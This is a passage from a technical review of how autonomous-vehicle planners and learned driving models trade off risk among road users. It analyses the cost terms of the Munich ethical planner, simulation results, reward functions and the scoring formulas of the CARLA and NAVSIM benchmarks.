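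That choice is hard to defend on the planner's own harm scale, which scores harm as the probability that a collision causes a serious injury. A certain collision with a harm of 0.6 means a 60% chance of serious injury, and a 50% chance of a collision with a harm of 1 means a 50% chance. So the planner picks the option that gives one person a 60% chance of serious injury and the other a 50% chance over the one that gives both a 50% chance. The worst-off term would make more sense if the harm score measured how severe an injury is.

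The equality and worst-off terms can decide between options whose total risk is equal. In the ordinary trolley problem, where either five people die or one does, both terms give a tie, and the total-risk term favours killing the one. Geisslinger and colleagues then change the case so that each of the five would suffer a harm of only 0.2, with death counted as 1. The total is now 1 either way, and the equality and worst-off terms favour spreading the harm over five people instead of killing one.

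### When equality makes people worse off

Suppose a cyclist faces the same risk on two trajectories, but one of them is more dangerous for the car's passengers. The greatest possible harm is the same on both, so the worst-off term makes no difference. With weights of 1, the other costs are:

| Trajectory | Passengers' risk | Cyclist's risk | J_B | J_E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer for passengers | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.055 |
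| More dangerous for passengers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The planner picks the second trajectory, which quadruples the passengers' risk without reducing the cyclist's. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

Levelling down lowers the planner's cost whenever the equality weight w_E is more than half the total-risk weight w_B, regardless of how many people are nearby. If the safest person's risk rises by a small amount d and no one else's changes, the total-risk cost rises by w_B d/n. The gap between that person and each of the others narrows by d, so the equality cost falls by 2w_E d/n.

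Equal weights fail this test. In the thesis, Geisslinger replaced them with 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, based on an online survey. These weights pass because they give the safer trajectory in the example a lower cost (0.0169) than the more dangerous one (0.0212). Engineers could also avoid levelling down by giving extra weight to high risks instead of penalising differences in risk. If the planner added up the squares of the risks, for example, the cost would be 0.0017 for the safer trajectory and 0.0032 for the more dangerous one.

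At least one later model has the same problem. Wei and Wang adjust predicted trajectories using close variants of the first three terms, weighted equally, which they call safety, care and responsiveness. The care term is supposed to protect pedestrians and cyclists, but its formula penalises any difference between two road users' risks, even when the pedestrian is the safer of the two.

Wei and Wang also normalise the terms differently, so equality counts for more as the number of road users grows. By their printed formulas, if the safest person's risk rises slightly, the care cost falls by 4 times as much as the safety cost rises when there are two people, and by 36 times as much when there are ten. In the Munich planner with equal weights, this ratio is 2 for any number of people.

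### Less weight for those who cause the danger

The responsibility term lets the planner give less protection to someone whose behaviour creates a risk. Geisslinger and colleagues include it because they think it unfair to ignore who caused the danger, and because they worry that pedestrians will step in front of automated cars if they know the cars will stop. The second reason seems weaker, since a pedestrian can't see what value of r a car has assigned. The term could deter people only if they knew that such cars protect rule-breakers less.

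To assign responsibility, the planner calculates a reachable set for each road user, which is the area the person could physically reach by a given moment while obeying the traffic rules. If a possible collision lies inside a cyclist's set, the cyclist isn't responsible for it under those rules. If the cyclist could get there only by breaking a rule, such as by running a red light, the cyclist gets some responsibility. The planner can similarly hold a driver responsible for running into the vehicle in front.

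Motor vehicles also get a small r for their mass, however well their drivers behave. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that there would be hardly any road deaths without motor vehicles, so people who use them have a special duty to protect others. If a car has an r of 0.1 and a cyclist has an r of 0, the total-risk part of the cost function multiplies the driver's risk by 0.9 and the cyclist's by 1. A lorry driver's risk would count for less than a car driver's, though many lorry drivers have no choice about what they drive.

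The formula in the preprints contains an error that matters. Geisslinger and colleagues print the responsibility term as a plain sum, as above, but divide the total-risk term by n. The combined weight on a person's risk is then

w_B (1/n − rᵢ)

which is negative whenever r is greater than 1/n. With ten road users and an r of 0.3, the weight is −0.2w_B, so this part of the formula counts more danger to that person as an improvement. With 20 road users, any r above 0.05 is enough. Even drivers who have done nothing wrong could reach that level because of their vehicle's mass.

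The preprints state that using w_B for both terms prevents this, but that works only if both terms are also divided by n. Geisslinger corrected the formula in the thesis, warning that the car might otherwise try to increase a responsible person's risk. Dividing the responsibility term by n makes the combined weight w_B(1 − rᵢ)/n, which is always positive. The published simulations left responsibility out, so the error didn't affect their results.

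The correction still doesn't guarantee that the planner will never gain from putting a responsible person in more danger, because of the equality term. For the safest person in a scene, the full weight is

(w_B (1 − r) − 2w_E) / n

With the survey weights, this turns negative when r exceeds about 0.55. For example, the driver of a heavy van who ran a red light might have an r of 0.6 and still be the person at the lowest risk at the junction. The planner's cost would then fall as the van driver's risk rose. With equal weights, it would fall even if r were 0.

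Judging responsibility also requires information that a car often doesn't have. A pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because somebody is chasing her, and Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the software can't tell the difference. A driver who swerves into the car's lane may be avoiding a child whom the car's sensors can't see. The planner also leaves out age, so it can't give a six-year-old who runs after a ball a lower r than an adult who does the same.

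Geisslinger acknowledges that people may see the term as punishment, and suggests thinking of it as a duty to avoid collisions, like that of a driver who must give way. This describes ordinary right-of-way rules well, but it is less convincing once someone has broken a rule and the planner is calculating how much room to leave. The thesis leaves open what r should be for each kind of violation.

### The Munich simulations

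Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for comparing planners. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic from the United States, Europe and China, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The scenarios are so hard that the winning planners in the two phases of a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% and 50% of them. The risks measured in these tests are therefore much higher than on real roads and are useful only for comparing planners.

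The team compared the three planners whose weight files it published: the "ethical" one, which gives equal weight to total risk, equality and the worst-off; the "selfish" one (called "ego" in the files); and the "standard" one. The team left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users never reacted to the car, so it made little sense to hold them responsible for avoiding collisions.

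Most risks in the simulations were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks than the standard planner for every group. The ethical planner's highest risks to vulnerable road users were clearly lower than the selfish planner's, while the risks to its own car were similar. But in the simulated collisions, other road users as a whole suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

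In the thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and also with each term alone. The table gives the total harm from collisions across all 2,000 scenarios.

| Planner | People in the car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users among them | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
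| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Three terms combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Most of the reduction in total harm came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused only slightly more than half as much harm as the standard one, and it more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users, because avoiding a collision protects both sides. The combined planner reduced total harm only slightly further. Compared with the selfish planner, it lowered harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91 and raised harm to people in the car by 0.51.

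The rest of the shifted harm went to people in other vehicles. Harm to them rose from 3.16 with the selfish planner to 4.23 with the combined one, calculated by subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the harm to all road users outside the automated car. They took on about twice as much of the added harm as the people in the automated car did. Geisslinger describes only part of this change, the shift from vulnerable road users to the automated car.

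The results also give little support for adding the equality and worst-off terms. Using the total-risk term alone led to less harm than the combination for people in the car, for other road users and overall. The combination did better only for vulnerable road users, by 0.08, which a single accident could account for.

The planner that considered only equality protected vulnerable road users best. Compared with the planner that considered only total risk, it reduced the harm to them by 0.69 but increased the harm to people in vehicles, including the automated car, by 6.03. Levelling down may explain part of this increase. The planner that considered only the worst-off did even worse, and vulnerable road users suffered more harm under it than under the selfish planner. This is probably because a planner that ignores probability may choose a likely collision to avoid an unlikely one that would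 be slightly more severe.

Comparing only the 100 highest risks also understates the added risk to passengers. The combined planner's highest risks to its own car were only slightly above the selfish planner's, but the average risk to the car, which a buyer comparing the two would care about, was 49% higher, at 3.42 in 100,000 instead of 2.29.

The planners would be hard to tell apart by watching them drive. Geisslinger found that the selfish and combined planners usually chose almost the same trajectory, and that the differences showed up only over many scenarios. In some scenarios, though, the best positions two seconds ahead under total risk, equality and worst-off were more than 10 metres apart on average.

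The Technical University of Munich announced in a press release that researchers would test the software on public roads with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Until then, they had validated it only in simulations. Road tests could show whether the planner works with real sensors and with people who react to it. But they would provide little evidence of how it shares harm, because a single research car should have very few collisions.

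### Criticism of the principles

The planner's use of ethics also started a debate. Kirchmair and Paulo responded with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), in the journal that had published the Munich paper. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the published criticism, critics object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

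Conflict between principles isn't necessarily a flaw, since people also care about both total harm and fairness. The weights settle cases in which the two conflict. But the weights are hard to justify, because neither utilitarianism nor a theory of equality specifies how much extra harm to accept for a given gain in fairness.

The charge of taking principles out of context seems strongest against the worst-off term. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and by the worst-off he meant people with the poorest prospects in life, whereas the planner applies the idea to whoever would suffer most in one possible collision. The term is based on the maximin rule, which Geisslinger and colleagues themselves described in 2021 as a strategy for situations where nobody knows the probabilities. The Munich planner estimates those probabilities but leaves them out of this one term.

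The philosopher Derek Leben had already proposed a Rawlsian rule for cars in 2017. The car would estimate each person's chance of survival and choose the action that self-interested people would accept if they didn't know which of those involved they would be. Leben argued that such people would choose the action that makes the lowest chance of survival as high as possible. Geoff Keeling replied in 2018 that such a rule gives too much weight to the worst-off person's claims. The Munich team accepts that objection to using the rule alone, but argues that suitable weights can overcome it.

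In the thesis, Geisslinger defends the combined planner on practical grounds, arguing that philosophers tend to look for complete and consistent theories while engineers try to improve on what exists, and that the planner is a first suggestion others can correct. This is a fair answer to someone who expects a perfect theory, but it doesn't answer the objection to the worst-off term, because planners that use total risk alone are simpler and did about as well in Geisslinger's own test.

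Kirchmair and Paulo also disagree with the idea that managing risk lets engineers avoid choices between lives. In their later book, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they argue that the public has to decide whom cars should save. The Munich team tries to avoid such decisions by sharing risk before anyone knows who will be hurt. But over many trips, the planner's weights still affect who gets hurt, as does a car's usual lane position.

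### Moral claims of different strength

In 2020, Katherine Evans and colleagues proposed another way to treat road users differently, called ethical valence theory. In this theory, each road user has a moral claim on how the car behaves, and the car has to respond to these claims, which can differ in strength, when it chooses what to do. A cyclist, for example, could have a stronger claim to protection than a passenger, who chose to travel by car and benefits from the trip. Designers can use the theory to represent several moral positions, so that people can compare the driving that results from each, because it doesn't set one correct order of claims.

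In the cyclist case, some people might rank the cyclist's claim above the passenger's, while others might treat the two as equal. With a weighted sum, a designer could give the cyclist priority by counting the cyclist's risk twice. The car would then reduce the cyclist's risk by 3 in a million even if doing so raised the passenger's by 5 in a million, which the total-risk term would rule out. The designer would still have to justify a factor of 2 rather than 1.5 or 10.

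Geisslinger and colleagues cite this work when they discuss the moral claims of vulnerable road users, but they include those claims only through the small responsibility value for motor vehicles. This mixes two reasons why someone may have a weaker claim to protection, that they are already well protected or that they have done something wrong. Evans's approach can keep these reasons separate, and many people would want the car to treat them differently.

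Geisslinger also rejected several other rules. Asking everyone involved for consent is impossible when the car plans ten times a second. Choosing at random would sometimes make the car pass over the trajectory it rated best, which would be hard to justify after a crash, even though a random choice can seem fair because nobody's judgement influences it. Geisslinger ruled out pure egoism and pure altruism because both depend on knowing which person is in one's own car, while under Rawls's test of fairness people must choose without knowing their own position.

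### Planning from other people's perspective

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested egoistic and altruistic planners in simulation, along with a "collective" planner that considers both sides. The egoistic cost, J_e, covers the car's risk of colliding with each of the other road users. The altruistic cost, J_a, covers their risks of colliding with the car. The collective cost is the average of the two:

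J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The collective planner therefore minimises total risk, like the Munich total-risk term. It has no terms for equality, the worst-off or responsibility.

The main difference is how the planner estimates other people's risk. A driver may not have noticed a car overtaking in the blind spot. If the car then cuts in front, its planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe while the driver sees it as dangerous. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore include each road user's uncertainty about what the car will do in the risk estimate. The car can't measure that uncertainty, so it estimates how predictable its plan would look to other road users.

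Tolksdorf and colleagues say the Munich planner ignores both this difference in uncertainty and differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. They are right about uncertainty, since the planner uses only the car's uncertainty about others. Their criticism about harm is too strong, because the planner's harm model scores each party's harm separately.

The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest were at merging points and on a US highway. They simulated each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the collective and altruistic planners, setting other people's uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic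 planner had the worst total because it put the car at much higher risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

Extra consideration for others barely reduced progress with the collective planner, whose average distance travelled was within 2% of the egoistic planner's in all three types of scenario. The altruistic planner's distance fell more, by 11% at T-junctions when other people's uncertainty was high.

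In one example, a car had to turn left across traffic at a T-junction. The egoistic planner turned before another vehicle arrived, while the other two stopped and let the vehicle pass. In a merging example, the collective planner took a narrow gap when it assumed other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when it assumed they couldn't. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this behaviour socially acceptable. It may also give attentive drivers less room than inattentive ones.

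The percentages depend on assumptions about what other road users know. Models of how a driver sees an automated car are at an early stage, so the researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand. The reduction in other people's risk cost varies widely with the level chosen, and nobody knows which level is closest to real traffic. The other vehicles in the simulations also followed fixed paths, so a driver's uncertainty couldn't cause a collision. In real traffic, a surprised driver might brake or swerve and cause a crash.

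The researchers also measured success with the same risk costs that the planners were trying to minimise, so one would expect other people's risk cost to be lower with a planner that includes it than with one that ignores it. The more useful finding is that the car's own risk cost rose by less than a tenth. The study doesn't show how many injuries this trade-off would prevent, because a 20% fall in risk cost needn't mean 20% fewer injuries.

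## Rewards, driving data and benchmark scores in learned planners

The planners described so far follow written formulas, so readers can work out how they trade danger against delay. A learned planner is a neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory. Its trade-offs come from training, and none of its internal numbers is labelled as the weight on a cyclist's safety. Developers usually start by training the network to copy recorded driving. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out manoeuvres, often in simulation, and a reward function scores the results. Developers also compare planners on public benchmarks, and some train directly on the benchmark's score.

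### What a planner inherits from human drivers

Behaviour cloning, or copying recorded drivers, is the typical way to train a driving network, according to *RoaD* (2025). The network receives the car's sensor recordings and learns to output what the driver did next. NVIDIA trained and tested the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries.

Such recordings show trade-offs only through drivers' actions. A driver who passes the cyclist to save 8 seconds, at the risk of 0.000005 used earlier, acts as if avoiding one unit of risk were worth less than 1.6 million seconds. The driver has probably never thought of this figure, and behaviour cloning doesn't calculate it. If seven in ten recorded drivers pass in that situation, a network that reproduces this mix will also pass about seven times in ten.

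The recordings also rarely show risky driving ending in a crash. If each pass has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, 100,000 recorded passes will include about one crash. In the rest, drivers who took a dangerous gap arrived as safely as those who waited for a better one, and the network learns from both.

Reinforcement learning can have the same limitation if the reward only measures closeness to the recorded driver. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) uses this reward for a model that plans from a camera image:

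r = 1 / (1 + D)

Here D is the average squared distance between the planned positions and the driver's actual positions at six moments over the next three seconds. Suppose the recorded driver passed the cyclist at 10 m/s. With distances in metres, the reward for several alternatives would be:

| Planned trajectory | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the driver exactly | 0 | 1.00 |
| Passes half a metre farther from the cyclist | 0.25 | 0.80 |
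| Passes half a metre closer to the cyclist | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Stays behind the cyclist at 5 m/s | about 95 | 0.01 |

Leaving the cyclist more room than the driver did lowers the reward as much as leaving less, and waiting earns almost nothing. If the driver had left only 40 centimetres, the closer pass would hit the cyclist and still earn 0.80, because the reward formula has no collision term.

Developers can influence what the network copies by choosing which recordings it learns from. The people who labelled data for Alpamayo-R1 removed examples of illegal or unsafe driving, so their idea of "unsafe" affected which trade-offs the model learned. One category for selecting recordings covers cases where the car doesn't yield to pedestrians or cyclists who want to cross, either because it has right of way or because they let it go first. It is hard to tell from a recording whether the pedestrians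 or cyclists wanted to wait or felt they had to.

A cloned planner can be more dangerous than the drivers it copies, even if it has learned their preferences perfectly. A small steering error can put the car somewhere that no recorded driver went, where the network has no good example to follow and may make a larger error. *RoaD* reduces this problem by training the network further on simulated drives, which cut simulated collisions by 54%.

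Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer a reward function from recorded driving. If the function had a simple formula, people could read its weights. But Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can check whether the inferred reward is right without already knowing the right one. They suggest testing it the same way as hand-written rewards.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

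In 2021, Knox and colleagues developed such tests and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the researchers, and could calculate scores with nine of the reward functions. The first test compared crashing halfway to the destination with staying parked. Almost anyone would prefer to stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

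The second test finds the indifference point, the crash rate at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. If p is the share of trips that succeed, then at this point

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Suppose success earns +100, staying parked earns 0, a crash earns −200, and a trip is 10 km long. Then 100p − 200(1 − p) = 0, so p is 2/3, or two successful trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway, the car drives 2.5 trip lengths per crash, which is 25 km. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 25 km.

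With a reward of 100, a crash penalty of 200 is far too small to rule out every planner that crashes more than once in 500,000 km. The penalty would have to be about 5 million.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine indifference points with estimated crash rates for human drivers. Even the strictest reward function allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but the gap is far too large for either to explain. All the papers appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the results may not apply to current models.

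A 2019 reward function by Chen and colleagues, as Knox and colleagues report it, subtracts 10 points for a collision and adds about 4.9 for every tenth of a second at 5 m/s. A collision therefore cancels out about 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed, although it also ends the trip. The function also subtracts 1 point for every second of the trip. If an obstacle permanently blocks the road, the car loses 50 points by waiting until the 50-second limit and 10 by crashing into the obstacle. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes this as a general fault, since the penalties for lack of progress over a long wait can add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

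A time limit can affect how much danger is worth risking under a reward. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross junctions with a reward of 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Their reward was one of the two that scored a parked car above a crash. At junctions with a clear view, the time limit was 20 seconds, so a car that never moves scores −1. If a crossing takes 5 seconds, driving scores better than staying put when the car manages more than 5.2 successful crossings per crash. Where something blocked the view, the limit was 60 seconds, so a stationary car scores −3 and driving scores better above only 1.9 successful crossings per crash. Driving can therefore cause more than twice as many crashes per successful crossing and still outscore staying put at the junctions where the car can see less.

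Researchers seem to have set these numbers without calculating what they implied. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, changing weights or terms until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. Tuning a reward this way fits it to one learning algorithm and one amount of training, and nobody has checked its effects elsewhere. Because crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, the tuning also fails to reveal a crash penalty far too small for real roads.

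Thirteen of the 19 reward functions also gave credit for behaviour that usually goes along with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or overtaking. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning, but it may change which driving earns the most reward. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

### Penalties that teach a car not to move

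Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained network drives badly, so under a severe penalty it may learn never to move. In the example above, a network that crashes on half its trips averages −50 per trip even with a crash penalty of only 200, compared with 0 for staying parked. With a penalty of 5 million, driving would score better than staying parked only if the car crashed on fewer than 1 in 50,000 trips, a rate the network can't reach without practice.

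Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a low penalty in the final reward. Developers could start with a network that already drives fairly well, such as one trained on recordings. They could also start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the example, a penalty of 50 would let the beginner practise, since its trips would then average +25. The penalty would rise to 5 million by the end of training.

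Newer experiments confirm the problem. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), one of the older rewards used for comparison favoured speed over safety, and the car's collision rate stayed high throughout training. Rewards made up mostly of penalties gave too little incentive to drive. Cars trained on two other rewards, both written by language models, had collision rates of 77% and 93%. These results show that developers need some positive reward for driving, but they don't show that the final penalty for a crash has to be low.

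### The CARLA driving score

Benchmarks contain trade-offs of the same kind, and researchers who want to top a ranking have a reason to adopt them. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard, on which planners drive along set routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current score:

driving score = R / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route the car completes, n is the number of infractions of each type, and c is the penalty coefficient for that type. A full route without infractions scores 100.

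| Infraction | Coefficient | Score for a full route with one infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Taking over 4 minutes in a blocked scene | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 |

The last column also gives the percentage of the route a car would have to complete without infractions to get the same score. Hitting one pedestrian and finishing scores the same as stopping halfway with no infractions. If a car could complete only 55% of the route without hitting something, it would score higher by hitting a vehicle and finishing (58.8), but not by hitting a pedestrian and finishing (50).

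Hitting one pedestrian lowers the score as much as running four stop signs. Running a red light carries the same penalty as staying stuck for four minutes, and the penalty for a collision doesn't depend on its speed. The score also penalises cars that drive much more slowly than nearby traffic, by up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route. A car that gets the full penalty in all four quarters scores 38.5, less than a car that keeps up with traffic and hits a pedestrian.

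The CARLA score fails the first test of Knox and colleagues. A parked car scores 0, while a car that drives halfway, hits a pedestrian and stops scores 25. The score has no indifference point, because even a car that crashes on every trip scores higher than one that never leaves. This makes some sense in a contest, since the organisers would learn nothing from a parked car, but training a planner on the score would be dangerous.

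CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* previously multiplied the score by a factor below 1 for every infraction, so several infractions could reduce it to nearly zero. When CARLA changed the formula in March 2025, it explained that entrants had discovered they could score higher by ending the simulation partway than by trying to finish.

The new formula removes this incentive by lowering the score by a smaller proportion for each further infraction. Suppose a car hits one pedestrian in every quarter of the route. It scores 12.5 if it stops after the first quarter and 20 if it finishes, having hit four people. If the formula instead halved the score for each pedestrian, finishing would score only 6.25. The organisers wanted entrants to complete their routes, and the change achieves that, but it also rewards a car that hits people at a steady rate for driving on.

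### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses recordings of real traffic. The planner sees the start of a scene and chooses a trajectory for the next four seconds, and a simple simulation plays it out while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The first version had this score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The terms in brackets cover time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). The second version, which *Latent-WAM* (2026) writes out in one line, adds three terms and splits comfort into two:

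EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC is for driving in the correct direction, TLC for obeying traffic lights and LK for keeping to the lane. HC and EC are the comfort terms.

The multiplied terms work almost like hard constraints, because no amount of progress can make up for a zero. The added terms can offset one another, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes. TTC is also either 0 or 1. According to *iPad* (2025), it drops to 0 if the car would hit something within one second by continuing at the same speed in the same direction. A car that stays 1.1 seconds away from a collision therefore gets no penalty. A car that fails the test loses 5/16 of the score, but it can make up for this by raising its progress from 0.4 to 1 and its lane-keeping score from 0 to 1.

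Unlike the CARLA score, the NAVSIM score rates a stationary car above one that hits somebody. In one scene of NAVSIM's second version, a car that stands still and does nothing else wrong scores 11/16, or 0.69, while a car that hits a road user scores 0 and a perfect drive scores 1. A car that hits someone in fewer than 31% of scenes and drives perfectly in the rest therefore has a higher average score than a stationary car. If a scene covers 40 metres and crashes happen halfway through, that threshold is about one crash every 110 metres.

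The cyclist case is less extreme. Suppose that staying behind the cyclist gives the car half the possible progress, and so a score of 13.5/16, or 0.84. An otherwise perfect pass has a higher expected score if the chance of hitting the cyclist is below 16%. At the 1 in 100,000 chance used earlier, the planner would pass to gain even a tiny amount of progress. The score measures progress against a reference planner, PDM-Closed, so waiting would get full marks for progress if PDM-Closed would also have stayed behind the cyclist.

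NAVSIM's designers didn't intend these figures as acceptable crash rates. They took the weights of 5, 5 and 2 from PDM-Closed and a 2023 contest, and found that the top three entries in their own 2024 contest stayed in the same order when the weights were equal. This is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that a planner trained on the score would drive the same way with other weights.

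Some developers train planners on the NAVSIM score. *iPad* computes the score's terms during training and uses them to rate the trajectories its network proposes. *CLOVER* (2026) uses the official score as its main measure of trajectory quality. The score's weights have thus passed from one rule-based planner to a contest, then to a benchmark, and then to newer planners.

The second version also uses the recorded driver as a standard. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that if the driver scored 0 on a term, the planner gets full marks for it. This is meant to avoid penalising planners unfairly, for example when roadworks force every driver to cross a line, but it can also excuse bad habits. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the limits for driving on the wrong side: up to 2 metres carries no penalty, 2 to 6 metres halves the score, and anything longer reduces it to 0. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 6 metres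 in 0.6 seconds, so using the opposite lane to pass the cyclist would normally score 0. If the recorded driver also passed there, the planner can do so without a penalty.

Scores from the second version aren't always comparable, because some are computed on older scenes without the second of the official test's two stages. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the test, advises against reporting such scores.

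### Rewards in current driving models

NVIDIA has published more about its driving rewards than most papers on cloned planners contain, although the most important numbers are missing. Alpamayo-R1 produces a written explanation along with each trajectory. After learning from recordings, it goes through reinforcement learning with three rewards: one for the quality of the explanation, one for whether the trajectory matches it, and one for the trajectory itself. The trajectory reward is

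r = λ_L2 × (squared distance from the recorded path) + λ_coll × (1 if there is a collision) + λ_jerk × (jerk)

The λs are weights, which must be negative for the terms to act as penalties. The definition gives no values for them, so readers can't calculate how much extra jerk or distance from the recorded path would carry the same penalty as a collision.

The formula still gives some idea of how the model learns to behave behind the cyclist. During training, the model produces several trajectories for the same scene and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. If none collides, the collision term is the same for all, so only jerk and distance from the recorded path separate them. A pass that leaves 10 centimetres can then earn a higher reward than one that leaves a metre, if it is closer to what the driver did. The explanation reward also favours doing what the driver did, because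 another AI model grades each explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation of the driver's action. If the driver passed, an explanation for waiting is likely to get a low grade.

NVIDIA's newer tool, AlpaGym, trains models on complete simulated drives, so they experience the consequences of their own steering. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) announced it with default rewards, and a technical guide from NVIDIA gives the weights of a suggested first reward:

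| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress | 1.0 |
| Any collision | −10.0 |
| Leaving the road | −5.0 |
| Distance from the recorded path | −0.01 |

The guide doesn't define the unit of progress, which determines how much driving offsets a collision. If progress is the share of the route completed, a successful drive earns 1 and a crash halfway earns −9.5. Ignoring the small path term, driving then earns the same as staying parked if the car crashes once every ten route lengths, or every 2 km for 20-second drives at 10 m/s. If progress is in metres, 10 metres of driving offset a collision, and a crash halfway through the same drive earns 90, while staying parked earns 0.

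NVIDIA presents this reward as an intentionally simple starting point and advises developers to add terms for the failures they see in simulation. This resembles the trial-and-error process that Knox and colleagues warned about. They consider such changes appropriate if watching the car has changed the designer's understanding of good driving, but not if the only aim is to make the car learn better. The quick-start command on the code page for NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* uses the same named reward, so developers who follow the instructions will begin with it.

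Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model that NVIDIA has released for commercial use, was also trained with reinforcement learning. The announcements don't include its reward weights. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) still listed the Alpamayo-R1 paper as the technical report for the whole family.

Other researchers have moved towards simpler rewards. *CaRL* (2025) replaces a long sum of terms with one main goal, completing the route. An infraction either ends the drive or multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. An algorithm that failed at large scale with a popular summed reward improved with this one. The resulting planner scored 64 on a set of long CARLA routes, well above other planners trained by reinforcement learning. A simple reward is also easier to check. For example, if ending the drive were the only penalty for a crash, crashing halfway would again earn more than staying parked,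 because the car would keep half the reward instead of getting none.

### Whose risk the rewards count

The most common safety term in driving rewards is a fixed penalty for any collision. Abouelazm and colleagues object that this penalises a low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They found two papers that vary the penalty with who or what the car hits, which they recommend. A 2018 reward by Liang and colleagues subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else. But it also subtracts 100 for driving onto the pavement, so the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is no larger than the penalty for driving onto an empty pavement.

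Most newer rewards don't make even this distinction. Alpamayo-R1's trajectory reward has a single collision term, as does the suggested AlpaGym reward, and NAVSIM gives a zero for hitting any road user. CARLA does penalise hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a vehicle, by a ratio of 10 to 7, but its list of penalties has no separate entry for cyclists. The Munich planner's harm model would usually make the difference much larger. None of these rewards and scores has a separate term for harm to the car's passengers, so none specifies how to weigh the passengers' risk against a cyclist's.

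Tests of the trained models leave out the same information. NVIDIA evaluated Alpamayo-R1 in 75 difficult simulated scenarios and measured how often the car left the road or came too close to another road user, without separating pedestrians and cyclists from vehicles. A model could therefore have fewer close encounters overall but more with cyclists, and the combined rate wouldn't show it. Geisslinger's simulations of the Munich planner did report harm by group, and so showed the shift of harm towards people in other vehicles. NVIDIA also reports a version of its score that counts only encounters for which the car is responsible, which excludes rear-end encounters. If the car brakes sharply for a cyclist and is hit from behind, that score doesn't change, although people in both cars may be hurt.

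## What is known about the trade-offs in vehicles on the road

Anyone can read the weights in the Munich and Apollo code, but the planners in commercial cars are proprietary. Evidence about their trade-offs has to come from crash investigations, recall notices, owner's manuals, patents and the way the cars drive. Crash investigators can learn the most, because they may get a car's data and ask the company why it chose certain settings. They did both after a test car run by Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a pedestrian in 2018.

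### Uber's limits on emergency braking

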